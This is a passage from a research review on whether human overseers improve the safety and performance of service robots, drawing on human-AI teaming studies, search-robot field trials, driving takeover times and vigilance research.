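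In practice c may fall too, because of automation complacency. A care home that wants its overseer to remain useful therefore has to ask for fewer, better-chosen overrides as the robot improves. For instance, it could tell staff not to override the robot's route and to step in only over matters such as who is getting the tea.

Overtrust lowers c, because people correct fewer of the machine's errors. Too little trust raises w, because they override more of its good decisions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an example in which Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an AI's predictions. The radiologists underweighted the predictions, and their average performance did not improve.

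### How often people catch what the AI misses

Two recent studies allow a rough estimate of c and w. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people judge 3,957 items, such as factual claims, conversations in which an AI might be lying, and plans that might be unsafe. The study compared the most common answer among three people with the answer from Sonnet, an AI model. The AI was right on 65.3% of items and people on 62.5%, but they often failed on different items. People were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%.

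If the human answer always replaced the AI's, people would correct about 37% of the AI's errors and spoil about 24% of its correct answers. With an AI this unreliable, the limit for w, the share of correct answers spoiled, is a little under 20%, so replacing every answer would lower accuracy. Always choosing the right answer when either the human or the AI had it would raise accuracy to 78.0%, but nobody has a method that can do this. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources of answers, with several rules for choosing between the human and the AI. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source.

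Help from the AI made people less useful as a check. When raters saw three candidate answers with reasons, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on items that it got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Both c and w in the calculation went down. In the part of the study closest to approving a robot's next task, people judged detailed plans. They recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, and 81.2% or 84.9% with it, depending on the kind of help.

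Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found even less to gain from combining people and AI. The AI scored 68.9% and people scored 49.9%. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the best method of combining the two added 0.4 points to the AI's score, a gain that could be due to chance. In a subset of items on which the AI was unsure, showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy changed by 5.3 points, which could also be due to chance.

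These numbers should not be applied directly to robots. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that the AI often got wrong, and the way they assigned help does not prove that it caused the changes. Both studies recruited members of the public online, and several researchers worked on both. For a robot, c and w should still be measured separately, because an overall success rate would not show which of the two needed fixing. A care home could run a trial in which the robot makes some planned mistakes, then count the mistakes that staff catch and the good deliveries they interrupt.

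### What a good team needs

A team can outperform both the person and the machine only if they make different mistakes. The person can improve on the machine's accuracy by at most the share of cases in which the machine is wrong and the person is right. A remote operator who sees only through the robot's cameras will tend to miss the same child that the robot misses, while a care worker across the room may see the child.

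Shi and colleagues found that errors were more strongly correlated between two AI models (0.60) than between a person and a model (0.41). A perfect referee, who always chose the right answer when either member of a pair had it, would have been right 74.9% of the time with the two models and at least 78.1% with a person and a model. In principle, this favours having a person rather than a second AI check an AI's decisions, but it does not show how to choose the right answer when the two disagree.

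The person should also know things that the machine does not. In a study by Lee and colleagues, described in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and told an AI system what to take into account. The system then made the assessment. It was 93% accurate with the therapists' input and 87% without it, while therapists alone were 75% accurate. Although the therapists were less accurate than the system, the process let them contribute what they knew without giving them the whole decision.

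Only three experiments in the 2024 data divided the work between people and AI in advance. In over 95% of the systems, the AI gave its view and a person made the final choice. In the second of the three experiments, by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI classified the images it expected to handle better than a person and passed on the rest. The team was 84% accurate, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In the third, people edited summaries that an AI had written, and the results were slightly worse than summaries that people wrote from scratch. The average synergy across the three was 0.22, but the interval was too wide to support a conclusion. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues again found more synergy where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This time the difference was statistically significant, but they warn that other features of those experiments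 might explain it.

A sensible division of tasks would leave braking to the service robot, in line with EU machinery law, and decisions about residents to the staff.

Finally, someone has to be able to tell which partner is right. The AI's own confidence is a poor guide. Xu and colleagues found that, on the deception tasks, it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. But people often have little else to go on. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that people can give a language model a new kind of task without any special training, and so may not know how well it will perform. The same will be true of a robot with a general-purpose model when someone first asks it to do a new task, such as folding a wheelchair.

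### Do explanations and confidence displays help?

Designers often try to help overseers by showing them the reasons for a decision or the system's confidence in it. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither made a significant difference to synergy. It was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. When people saw the AI's confidence it was −0.12, compared with −0.29 when they did not. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers should spend less effort on these features and more on how people and machines divide the work.

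That conclusion may have been too hasty. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that most gave people no chance to learn. The typical study had one session, about 30 decisions, no practice and no feedback on whether people's decisions were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included that kind of feedback in any condition. Synergy was −0.31 when people saw explanations without feedback and +0.30 when they had both, although the second estimate rested on just 24 comparisons and its interval ran from −0.18 to +0.48.

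People may plausibly need to see an explanation fail before they know how far to trust it. A display that reads "path clear" is more useful to a care worker who has learned that it is unreliable near the glass doors. But none of the ten studies deliberately varied feedback, so some other feature of the studies might explain the difference. *AutoAnalysis* found that explanations were associated with more augmentation, but it did not establish whether they help people catch errors or simply persuade them to accept good advice.

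Feedback is also harder to arrange with a robot than in a quiz. If a worker stops the robot because a child is near, nobody finds out whether it would have braked by itself. The worker may believe they prevented an accident when they only delayed the robot. A simulator, or a replay of the sensor log showing what the robot had detected and planned, could show whether it would have braked.

### How far do the findings reach?

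Few of the 2024 experiments resemble watching a machine move. Only eight of the 370 comparisons used video, and the rest mostly used still images, text and numbers, which don't change while a person thinks. In the case of the running child, an overseer who takes three seconds to reach the right decision is too late to act on it, so laboratory accuracy probably overstates c. Experiments with physical robots are a better guide to that kind of supervision.

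The average also combines tasks that have little in common. By a standard measure of variation, 97.7% of the spread between results came from something other than sampling error. Among the decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 comparisons showed synergy and 175 showed a loss. A care home that read only the average might expect a small loss from any overseer, when a large gain or a large loss would both be ordinary.

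Synergy compares the team with whichever partner turned out to be better, which a buyer may not know in advance. For someone who has already bought a robot and is deciding whether to have a person check its decisions, comparing the team with the machine alone is more useful. The team did better than the machine by 0.30, but the interval, −0.03 to 0.62, includes zero. The difference was −0.53 where the AI was the better partner and +2.20 where the person was. Many service robots are still worse than people at handling objects in an untidy room, so an overseer with enough time could help a great deal with that work.

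The most serious objection came from a reviewer for Nature Human Behaviour, who argued that people supervise algorithms in high-stakes work because they fear rare, severe errors, which average performance does not capture. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that the point was important and added a passage recommending measures that account for the harm each kind of error does. Their figures still use the original experiments' performance scores.

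The override calculation can account for differences in harm. If a missed error does K times as much harm as a needless override, the limit for w at 99% reliability rises from c/99 to Kc/99. If K is 100, an overseer who catches half the errors could interrupt half of all correct tea deliveries and still reduce the total harm. This is a good reason to accept false alarms when the danger is scalding or a fall, provided that stopping is safe.

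But the argument works only if the overseer catches the errors that cause harm. An overseer who notices every delivery to the wrong armchair but never notices a child approaching could have a fairly high c and still prevent no injuries. The experiments provide little evidence on this because severe errors are too rare to show up in them. A study in which 100 people make 30 decisions each covers 3,000 decisions, so a failure that happens once in 10,000 would probably not occur. The reviewer may well be right that human supervision protects against such failures, but testing this would require researchers to stage them among many uneventful trials and count how often people notice.

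## Do robots perform better with a human operator than without one?

In the best field test so far, search robots found more objects when a remote operator could redirect them, but most of the gain came from a single mission in which the robots working alone got stuck. The operators were experts, and a later experiment suggests that beginners may add nothing. Almost no studies have made this comparison with service robots near people. Both studies are still closer to conditions in a care home than the screen-based tests in which human-AI teams did worse, on average, than the better of the human or the AI alone.

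### Sixteen search missions

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) modelled the test in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* on the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US military's research agency. Teams sent robots into tunnels and caves to find objects such as ropes, backpacks and mannequins that stood in for survivors. A team scored only if it identified an object correctly and marked its location to within five metres. The robots in the study came from a team led by CSIRO, Australia's science agency, which tied for the top score in the 2021 final and came second on a tie-break. Most of the researchers work at CSIRO, so the test was not independent.

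The researchers first reviewed four one-hour runs in caves in Queensland. Operators drove robots by hand for a total of less than nine minutes of the four hours. Of the 16 objects scored, the robots detected 14 and an operator spotted the other two on the map. Every run had an operator, so the researchers could not compare these results with runs without one, but the results suggested that the robots might manage alone.

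The researchers then ran twelve 30-minute missions over three days at a test site in Brisbane. The three courses had 16 objects each and included ramps, stairs, loose ground and dead ends. Each mission used three or four robots, some on tracks and some of the four-legged Spot model. Two operators, each with experience of about 100 runs, did every course twice. The first time, they could drive a robot, give it a waypoint to head for or mark areas to search first. They drove by hand for about two minutes per mission. For 70% of the time, the robots worked autonomously under the operator's direction.

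The second time, the operators could not redirect the robots once the search began. They still had to confirm what the robots found, because the detection software raised many false alarms. Both times, a safety pilot with an emergency stop followed each robot on foot.

With an operator in control, the robots found 90 of 96 objects, compared with a reported 81 without one. They also covered about 11% more ground and found their first object after an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds instead of 3 minutes 2 seconds. The reported rate of safety stops was one per 563 minutes of combined robot running time with an operator and one per 371 minutes without one.

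Steering the robots left operators less time to look at what the robots found. Operators took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to open a new detection when they controlled the robots and 1 minute 8 seconds when they did not. In the first mission, a robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator did not look at the detection until almost 11 minutes into the mission and reported it nearly three minutes later. In the matching mission without control, a robot took over four minutes to detect the same mannequin, but the operator reported it six minutes earlier than in the first mission. Operators also rated the missions they controlled as more mentally and physically demanding.

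### How much the missions prove

The figure of 81 objects is too generous to the robots working alone. It includes two objects that the operator confirmed after the 30 minutes had run out, and Robinson and colleagues themselves state that these did not score. Counting only the objects confirmed in time gives 79. (A robot detected one of the late objects with 31 seconds left, so the delay there was partly the operator's.)

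| Missions | Objects found with an operator in control | Objects found without | Safety stops with | Safety stops without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 (16 with late finds) | 1 | 0 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 90 | 79 (81 with late finds) | 2 | 3 |

Missions 5 and 6 account for seven of the 11 objects separating the totals. In those missions, an added obstacle had created a narrow gap, and the robots working alone hardly explored beyond it. One got through, but its software gave it no new task on the far side. The operator, who could only watch, thought a couple of waypoints would probably have been enough. Excluding these two missions, the totals are 76 out of 80 with the operator and 72 without.

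That pair belongs in the comparison because freeing stuck robots is a large part of an operator's job. But one severe hold-up in six missions is a poor basis for estimating how often robots need such help. When the robots next ran that course alone, in mission 8, they found 14 objects in time and the other two just after, so the hold-up may have been partly bad luck. The operator's team did better in three of the six pairs, and the other three were tied. If operators made no difference, all three untied pairs would still favor the same side one time in four.

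The safety figures are even weaker evidence because they compare only two stops with three. With an operator in control, one robot fell into a ditch and a safety pilot stopped another on a steep ramp before it could fall. Without an operator, one robot caught on some equipment, another fell and a third pulled at temporary fencing. The reported intervals between stops also look about twice as long as they should be. Each condition had 19 robot runs of 30 minutes, or 570 robot-minutes in total. That gives one stop per 285 robot-minutes with an operator and one per 190 without. The researchers seem to have divided the combined robot time from both conditions by the number of stops in each, which would double both intervals without changing the ratio between them.

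The stops also don't show how well a remote operator works as a safeguard, because it was the safety pilots' job to stop the robots. One operator said, "I really don't concentrate too much on the safety aspects of the robots". That was reasonable on a course with a trained person behind every robot. In a care home, a remote operator might also assume that someone nearby will stop the robot, even though the staff are busy elsewhere.

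The operator-led mission always came first, so the operator had already seen the course by the second mission. This could explain some of the quicker reviews and the lower workload. It is less likely to explain why the robots found fewer objects on their own, since knowing the course would have helped the operator recognise genuine finds.

Both conditions also included a person, so the experiment measured the effect of letting that person redirect the robots, not the effect of having a person at all. Even that effect is slightly confounded, because operators in control could also correct an object's recorded position, and one of them attributed at least one point to this. The study had no condition in which people searched the course themselves, so it can't show whether the team did better than both people alone and robots alone.

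The missions partly support giving a care home's tea robot a remote operator who can free it from a rucked carpet. They provide no evidence on whether the operator would stop the robot for a running child, because the researchers cleared the course of everyone outside the experiment. The robots also date from 2022 or earlier. If newer ones get stuck less often, an operator will have fewer chances to help.

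### When taking over makes things worse

One of the operators described an earlier cave run, outside the experiment, in which he and a colleague lost confidence in the robots and took over. He said they "caused the robots to roll over and damage hardware". This is a single recollection, but it shows that mistakenly overriding a physical robot can cause an accident. Screen-based experiments miss this risk because a mistaken override in them produces only a wrong answer.

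The operators' reasons for stepping in sometimes had nothing to do with the robots. One said he had wanted to intervene more on a day when he was in a bad mood. But he also watched a Spot walk into a grassy area and fall, and thought he would have moved it away in time if he had been allowed to. After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they trusted them more and would intervene less.

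People who oversee service robots will rarely have that much practice. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested 27 people on a simulated version of one of the tracked CSIRO robots as it explored tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 had some background in AI or robotics, and five were experienced. Everyone watched the same four recorded scenarios, in which the robot got stuck or took a poor route at a planned point. Participants could intervene once in each scenario by placing a waypoint. The researchers then ran the simulation forward and compared how much ground the robot covered with how much it covered when left alone.

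Novices stepped in earlier, typically when the robot stalled or came close to an obstacle, while more experienced operators gave it time to recover. The paper cites a 2013 experiment by Lewis and colleagues in which novices also issued more stop commands. Placing the waypoint well also took skill. Experienced operators pointed the robot away from trouble, whereas others often left it facing the wrong way and, in one scenario, sent it into a narrow tunnel.

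The robot covered significantly more ground after help from experienced or intermediate participants than alone. After help from novices, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In one scenario, the robot did better alone than with help from any group. Nothing blocked the robot in that scenario, but late in the mission it went back into a tunnel it had already explored, and only a few participants noticed and corrected this. The rest had presumably used their one intervention on something that needed no fixing.

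Novices did not seem to realize how little their interventions helped. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced operators at 6.8. The intermediate group averaged only 4.2, although their interventions worked better than the novices'.

These differences are less certain than the published statistics suggest. The study had only five experienced operators, and the analysis appears to treat each person's four responses as if they came from four different people, which makes chance differences look more convincing. Participants could also intervene only once, so they could not correct a bad waypoint. But the results fit what Robinson and colleagues heard from their experts, who had learned over many runs to leave the robots alone.

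This lesson only partly applies to a care home. Jiang and colleagues measured ground covered, so stepping in early counted against a novice if the robot would have recovered anyway. When a child is near the tea robot, stopping too early is the safer mistake. The same operator may need to wait when the robot has trouble with a route but step in quickly when someone is close to it, which is hard to teach if the training covers only one of these situations.

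### Do people behave the same way in a simulator?

Simulators let researchers stage failures that would be dangerous or expensive with real robots, so it matters whether people oversee simulated robots as they would real ones. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) ran the same task with real and simulated robots. Each of 28 participants guarded server rooms in two campus buildings, with a patrol robot in each room, and had to keep the servers from overheating. If a robot detected an intruder, it alerted the participant, who had to reach the room before the intruder had spent 30 seconds at the keyboard. Half the participants walked around the real buildings, and the other half moved through an on-screen copy at their own measured walking speed.

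By the third and final trial, scores for protecting the servers from intruders averaged 0.88 in the real buildings and 0.91 on screen, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust in the robots and awareness of the situation did not differ significantly either. With only 14 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only very large differences, of roughly one standard deviation or more, so it doesn't establish that the two settings are equivalent.

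People clearly behaved differently in the two settings. In the real buildings, most stayed in a monitoring room, watched the video and went out when they had to. On screen, they more often patrolled between the rooms and tried to guess where the next intruder would appear. People found the work more physically demanding in the real buildings and more mentally demanding on screen. One person in the real buildings called the robots "glorified security cameras", while participants on screen more often described them as assistants.

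A simulated care home could therefore give a fair idea of how often staff respond to a robot's alerts but be wrong about where they will be when an alert arrives. Walking takes no effort in a simulator, whereas a tired care worker has good reason to watch the lounge from a desk and will then need longer to reach the mug or the child.

### Drilling holes and driving wheelchairs

The clearest test of a human safeguard would compare a person alone, a robot alone and the two together on the same physical job. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) come close in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*. They built a two-armed robot that drills holes, places brackets and fastens screws, and tested it on a laboratory mock-up of a façade. Ten novices had full control of the robot in some trials, using teleoperation with a virtual-reality headset, and shared control with its software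 in others. The robot also did the same work without an operator.

The robot performed best alone when the equipment was well calibrated and nothing unexpected happened. In a drilling test with disturbances too large for its program to correct, shared control worked better, and it was much less work for the operator than full teleoperation. Similarly, in the search missions, operators helped most when the robots met something their software could not handle. These results do not include a comparison with a skilled builder drilling the holes by hand, and a novice using a headset is a poor substitute for one.

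"Shared control" can mean taking turns, but this robot can also blend two commands:

movement = α × operator's command + β × robot's command, where α + β = 1

The researchers fixed the weights in advance for each skill and stage of the work. Suppose the operator's weight, α, is 0.25, and the operator commands a move of 10 millimetres left while the software commands 2 millimetres right. The drill moves 1 millimetre left (2.5 minus 1.5). Averaging works well when the two commands are similar, but it would be a dangerous way to avoid a child. If the overseer steered left, the robot steered equally far right and the weights were equal, the robot would go straight ahead.

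Chen and colleagues deal with such conflicts by ranking the commands. The emergency stop has the highest priority, followed by limits on force and working space, then the operator's commands, and finally the robot's planned movement. A service robot would need a similar ranking, and the EU's machinery rules on remote orders already suggest one.

Powered wheelchairs provide some of the few comparisons that involve frail people. *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* describes a test of CARMEN, a wheelchair that shares the steering with its user. Eighteen people with physical or cognitive disabilities, most of them older adults, drove it around a household course. Some could not finish when the chair only prevented collisions, but everyone finished when it helped steer. Shared steering was generally more efficient too, except for users with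 high cognitive ability, who may have resisted the chair's corrections.

This is good evidence that a machine can help a person who finds driving hard, but weak evidence for human oversight, because the machine is correcting the person. Other studies of assisted driving have the same limitation. Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues (2021), in *SWADAPT1*, set out to count the collisions of wheelchair users with neurological conditions, with and without an anti-collision system. *A Telemedicine Robot System for Assisted and Independent Living* compares the same people steering a robot around cardboard boxes manually and under shared control. Neither comparison includes a machine that drives by itself.

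| Study | Person in full control | Person and machine together | Machine with nobody steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and colleagues, search robots | Not tested | Yes | Yes, though a person confirmed the finds |
| Jiang and colleagues, simulated tunnels | Not tested | Yes | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, construction robot | By teleoperation only | Yes | Yes |
| CARMEN wheelchair | With collision prevention only | Yes | Not tested |
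| *SWADAPT1*, wheelchair | Yes | Yes | Not tested |

In an older study, *I call shotgun!*, more than 100 novices used a robot for a real search task. They did better when the robot drove with the person's support than when the person drove with the robot's support. The best results came when people concentrated on the search and gave only occasional directions. This is less discouraging for beginners than the tunnel experiment, but the study compares two ways of working together, so it can't show whether the robot needed a person's help.

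### Service robots near people

Very few studies of service robots that work among residents or the public compare a robot alone, a person alone and the two together, and none of the studies described here does. The closest is a field trial by Shiomi, Kanda and colleagues (2011), who put a humanoid robot at a train station to greet people and give directions, with a remote operator to help when needed. The operator was in control for 25% of the time, and the robot successfully guided 68% of visitors. Those figures are for the robot and operator together, and without comparable figures for the robot alone or for station staff, they do not show how much the operator contributed.

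Some service robots can't be tested without a person. *Examination of a Guidance Robot for Visually Impaired People* (Tobita, Sagayama and Ogawa, 2017) describes a hospital robot that steers according to how hard its user pushes on it and has no task without one. A robot that carries tea could be tested with and without an operator, but no responsible care home would let an unproven robot move hot drinks among frail residents with nobody ready to stop it. Any trial would probably need attendants like the safety pilots in Brisbane, and their stops would have to count as failures of the robot. The trial could start with lukewarm water and with staff playing the residents. It would still need many more than six pairs of runs, since a difference of two stops against three could easily reverse the next day.

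## Can a person step in quickly enough?

A person usually can't step in quickly enough to prevent a collision at close range. Even an attentive person needs a second or two to react, and a robot at walking pace covers two or three metres in that time. People have time to deal with slower problems, such as a robot stuck in a doorway or one taking a hot drink to the wrong resident. The best measurements come from automated driving, where researchers have timed thousands of people taking control back from a car, mostly in simulators.

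### The steps between danger and a stopped robot

To stop the tea robot for a running child, a remote operator has to notice the child, realize that the robot is not going to brake, choose what to do and move a hand to the control. The command then has to travel over the network, and the robot has to slow down.

Experiments seldom time each human step separately because the steps overlap. Researchers usually measure takeover time, the time from a warning or visible danger to the person's first effective control action. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 such studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. One of the fastest averages they cite, 0.87 seconds, came from drivers who only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared. Their comparisons also give a rough idea of what slows each step.

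| Step | In the lounge | Evidence from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Seeing the child on the screen | Drivers responded 1.4 s later to a visual warning than to a sound or vibration |
| Understanding | Realising that the robot will not brake | Other traffic added about 0.5 s |
| Choosing | Deciding whether to brake or steer | Averages were 0.3 s longer where drivers had to make this choice |
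| Acting | Reaching the control | Holding a phone or other device added 1.3 s |
| Transmission | Picture out, command back | Not measured; 0.3 s in the example below |
| Robot's response | Slowing to a stop | Not measured; 1 s in the example below |

The effects match the steps only approximately, since traffic also gives a driver more to choose between. The figures for warnings and traffic each come from at most five studies. The figure for choosing comes from comparing different experiments, so some other difference between them could explain it.

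### How far the robot travels

The distance d that a robot covers before it stops depends on its speed v, its braking deceleration a, the person's reaction time and the delay on the link:

d = v(t_person + t_link) + v²/2a

The first term is the distance travelled before the brakes come on, and the second is the braking distance. Suppose a robot moves at 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walking pace, and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is 0.75 metres. If an attentive operator reacts in 1.5 seconds and the link adds 0.3 seconds of latency, the robot travels 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 metres before braking and stops in about 3.5 metres. If the operator needs ten seconds to understand the situation, the robot travels about 16 metres, which is longer than many lounges. With an automatic safety function that reacts in 0.1 seconds, it stops in 0.9 metres.

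| Who stops the robot | Delay before braking | Distance at 1.5 m/s | Distance at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic safety function | 0.1 s | 0.9 m | 0.1 m |
| Attentive remote operator | 1.8 s | 3.5 m | 1.0 m |
| Remote operator with the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues (2.72 s) | 3.0 s | 5.3 m | 1.6 m |
| Remote operator who has lost track of events | 10.3 s | 16.2 m | 5.2 m |

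In the lounge, the child reaches the robot's path one second after coming into view. A robot on course to hit the child is 1.5 metres from that point when the child appears. The automatic function stops the robot 0.6 metres short, but the attentive operator's command takes effect 0.8 seconds after the collision. An attendant in the room, with no network delay and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, would still be half a second late.

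Stronger brakes would hardly help a human overseer. Doubling the deceleration cuts the attentive operator's stopping distance only from about 3.5 metres to 3.1, and a harder stop is more likely to spill the tea. Slowing the robot near the sofa helps much more. At half a metre per second, the same operator can stop it within a metre. But the formula covers only the robot's movement. In the 1.8 seconds before the brakes come on, the child runs more than five metres and may hit the robot no matter how slowly it is moving.

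### How long drivers take to respond

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average times for drivers to take over from automation, drawn from 129 studies with 4,556 people. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. They were about 2.3 seconds when a collision was close and 4.0 seconds when there was no urgency. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment. Drivers who were meant to be watching the road averaged 2.1 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds when the automation monitored the road for them. Only five of the studies used a real car.

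People take much longer when there is no hurry. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people used an automated car in a simulator while either monitoring the system or reading a newspaper. At intervals the car prompted them to take over, although nothing was wrong on the road. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers who were reading were slower and more variable, but the slowest response seems to have come from someone who was only monitoring the system. Digital Trends gives a median of 4.56 seconds and a maximum of 25.75 seconds for the undistracted drivers.

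This doesn't mean that anyone would take 25 seconds to brake for a child, because people tend to use the time they have. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers with a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average. But a care worker who hears the tea robot beep may not know whether it has found a child or a closed door, and may respond without hurrying unless the alert makes the urgency clear.

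Designs based on the average takeover time will also give the slowest people too little time. Most people take over fairly quickly, but a few take far longer, and Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that collisions occur among these slow responders. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite an experiment in heavy traffic where takeover took 3.52 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would need almost six seconds, and a robot moving at walking pace would travel nearly nine metres in that time.

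Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on how quickly people step in, and the two experiments on age in Liang and colleagues' review had conflicting results. But the participants were all fit to drive, so these results are little evidence of how quickly a frail resident could reach a stop button from an armchair.

Trained people can be faster. Liang and colleagues calculate that 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers took an average of 1.14 seconds. Those drivers were probably professional testers waiting for the car to fail, so their times are a better guide to how quickly a dedicated attendant would step in than to how quickly a family at home would.

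All of these times depend on a useful warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* reports tests of two real cars in situations their lane-keeping could not handle. The cars signalled the driver to take over only about half a second before they left the lane, and hardly anyone can respond in that time. If a warning comes too early, drivers may treat it as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the system predict how long a particular driver will need and add a margin. A service robot could similarly slow down sooner when its overseer is in another room.

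### Acting is not the same as being in control

Takeover time ends with the first effective action, such as pressing the brake, but steering well takes longer. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied 37 drivers in a simulator and found that they needed 35 to 40 seconds to settle into steady steering after the automation switched off. It switched off every six minutes in some drives, and in others when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. During the first minute of manual driving, drivers watched the road more steadily after the predictable handovers than after those triggered by looking away. However, handovers from a robot that needs help can rarely be scheduled.

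Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, found a shorter settling time of eight to ten seconds, measured by drivers' speed and weaving on simulated city roads. They also cite three studies in which drivers said "stable" when they felt in full control, after averages of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. These figures differ partly because the researchers measured different things on different roads. In earlier work, Gruden and colleagues saw some drivers press the brake and then do nothing else to avoid a crash, which would count as a successful takeover if only reaction time were measured.

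On real roads, too, a driver can take over and still get closer to a collision. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers who were supervising cars that steered and kept their distance automatically. In 2,031 of these takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of those cases, the minimum time to collision (how soon the two vehicles would hit if neither changed speed) was shorter in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, time to collision reached its minimum an average of about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

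The drivers did not necessarily make things worse. They presumably took over because the gap was closing, and nobody knows what the automation would have done next. Still, the result is a good reason to keep automatic braking active during a handover. The tea robot needs the same protection because its operator may give the first command well before they have a clear view of the room. EU machinery law already requires this protection during remote orders.

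### What carries over to a slow robot nearby

A service robot moves slowly, but its overseer may have less time to step in than a driver does. In the average takeover time, a car at 70 miles an hour travels about 85 metres. A robot at walking pace travels only about four, but it may be just a metre or two from a person. The experiments that Gruden and colleagues reviewed gave drivers an average of six seconds between the warning and the hazard. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second would reach a child 1.5 metres away in one second.

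Drivers also sit with the pedals at their feet. A care worker may have to put down a tray, cross the room and find a button on the back of a moving robot. The driving studies don't include these steps. A remote operator has the control at hand but may be busy with another robot when the alert arrives.

The times to first action apply best to stopping a wheeled robot, because pressing a button needs little skill and the robot can then stand still. The longer settling times matter more in teleoperation. An operator who takes over while the robot is holding a hot mug above someone's lap has to know where the mug is, which way the arm will move and whether the person is about to sit up. Nobody has established that this takes the same 10 to 40 seconds as returning to steady driving, but it would be rash to assume it takes less. If it is safe to hold still, the robot should do so while the operator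 looks.

### Why watching gets harder with time

During the Second World War, British airmen who searched for submarines on radar missed more and more of them as their watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory with his Clock Test, in which people watched a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review for the US National Academies on the work of tank crews. In many later experiments, at least half of the eventual loss in accuracy came within the first 15 minutes.

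People may still see the signal as well as before, but according to the review, they often become more reluctant to report it, probably because they learn how rare signals are. An operator watching the tea robot might therefore notice the child but wait to be sure before pressing the stop. Waiting reduces false alarms, which is useful on most days, but it takes time that the operator does not have. Short signals are also easier to miss. Detection improves with duration up to about four seconds, and the child is visible for only one second.

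In experiments by Adams and colleagues, people watched between six and 36 sources at once for hours with little or no decline in attention, although they still missed many signals. People who practise with frequent signals also do better later when signals are rare, which supports regular drills with staged emergencies. A busy lounge is more interesting than Mackworth's blank dial, so attention may fade more slowly there. But Mackworth's signals came every few minutes, while a care worker might wait months for a delivery that really needs stopping.

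Boredom is only part of the problem, as the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which often means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. But people get worse at a task they no longer practise, and handling a failure is likely to take more skill than usual. They also need to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that industrial operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process before taking control. A remote operator responding to a robot's request for help has no such time to prepare.

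Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this loss of awareness in 1995. People made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, ranging from none to full automation, until the system failed and they had to decide alone. Those who had not been involved in the decisions understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after the failure. Keeping people involved reduced the problem. Endsley and Kiris attributed the problem mainly to passive watching, since people who choose among options have to work out what the options mean.

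This suggests giving care home staff an active part in the job, such as choosing the order of deliveries, rather than asking them to watch the robot cross the room. They would then know where it was going and why.

### What a delayed link does to the operator

Latency affects stopping and steering differently. In an emergency stop, it simply adds to the distance the robot travels. If the operator's video is 0.2 seconds old and the stop command takes 0.1 seconds to arrive, a robot moving at walking pace is 30 centimetres ahead of where the operator sees it and travels another 15 centimetres before it receives the command.

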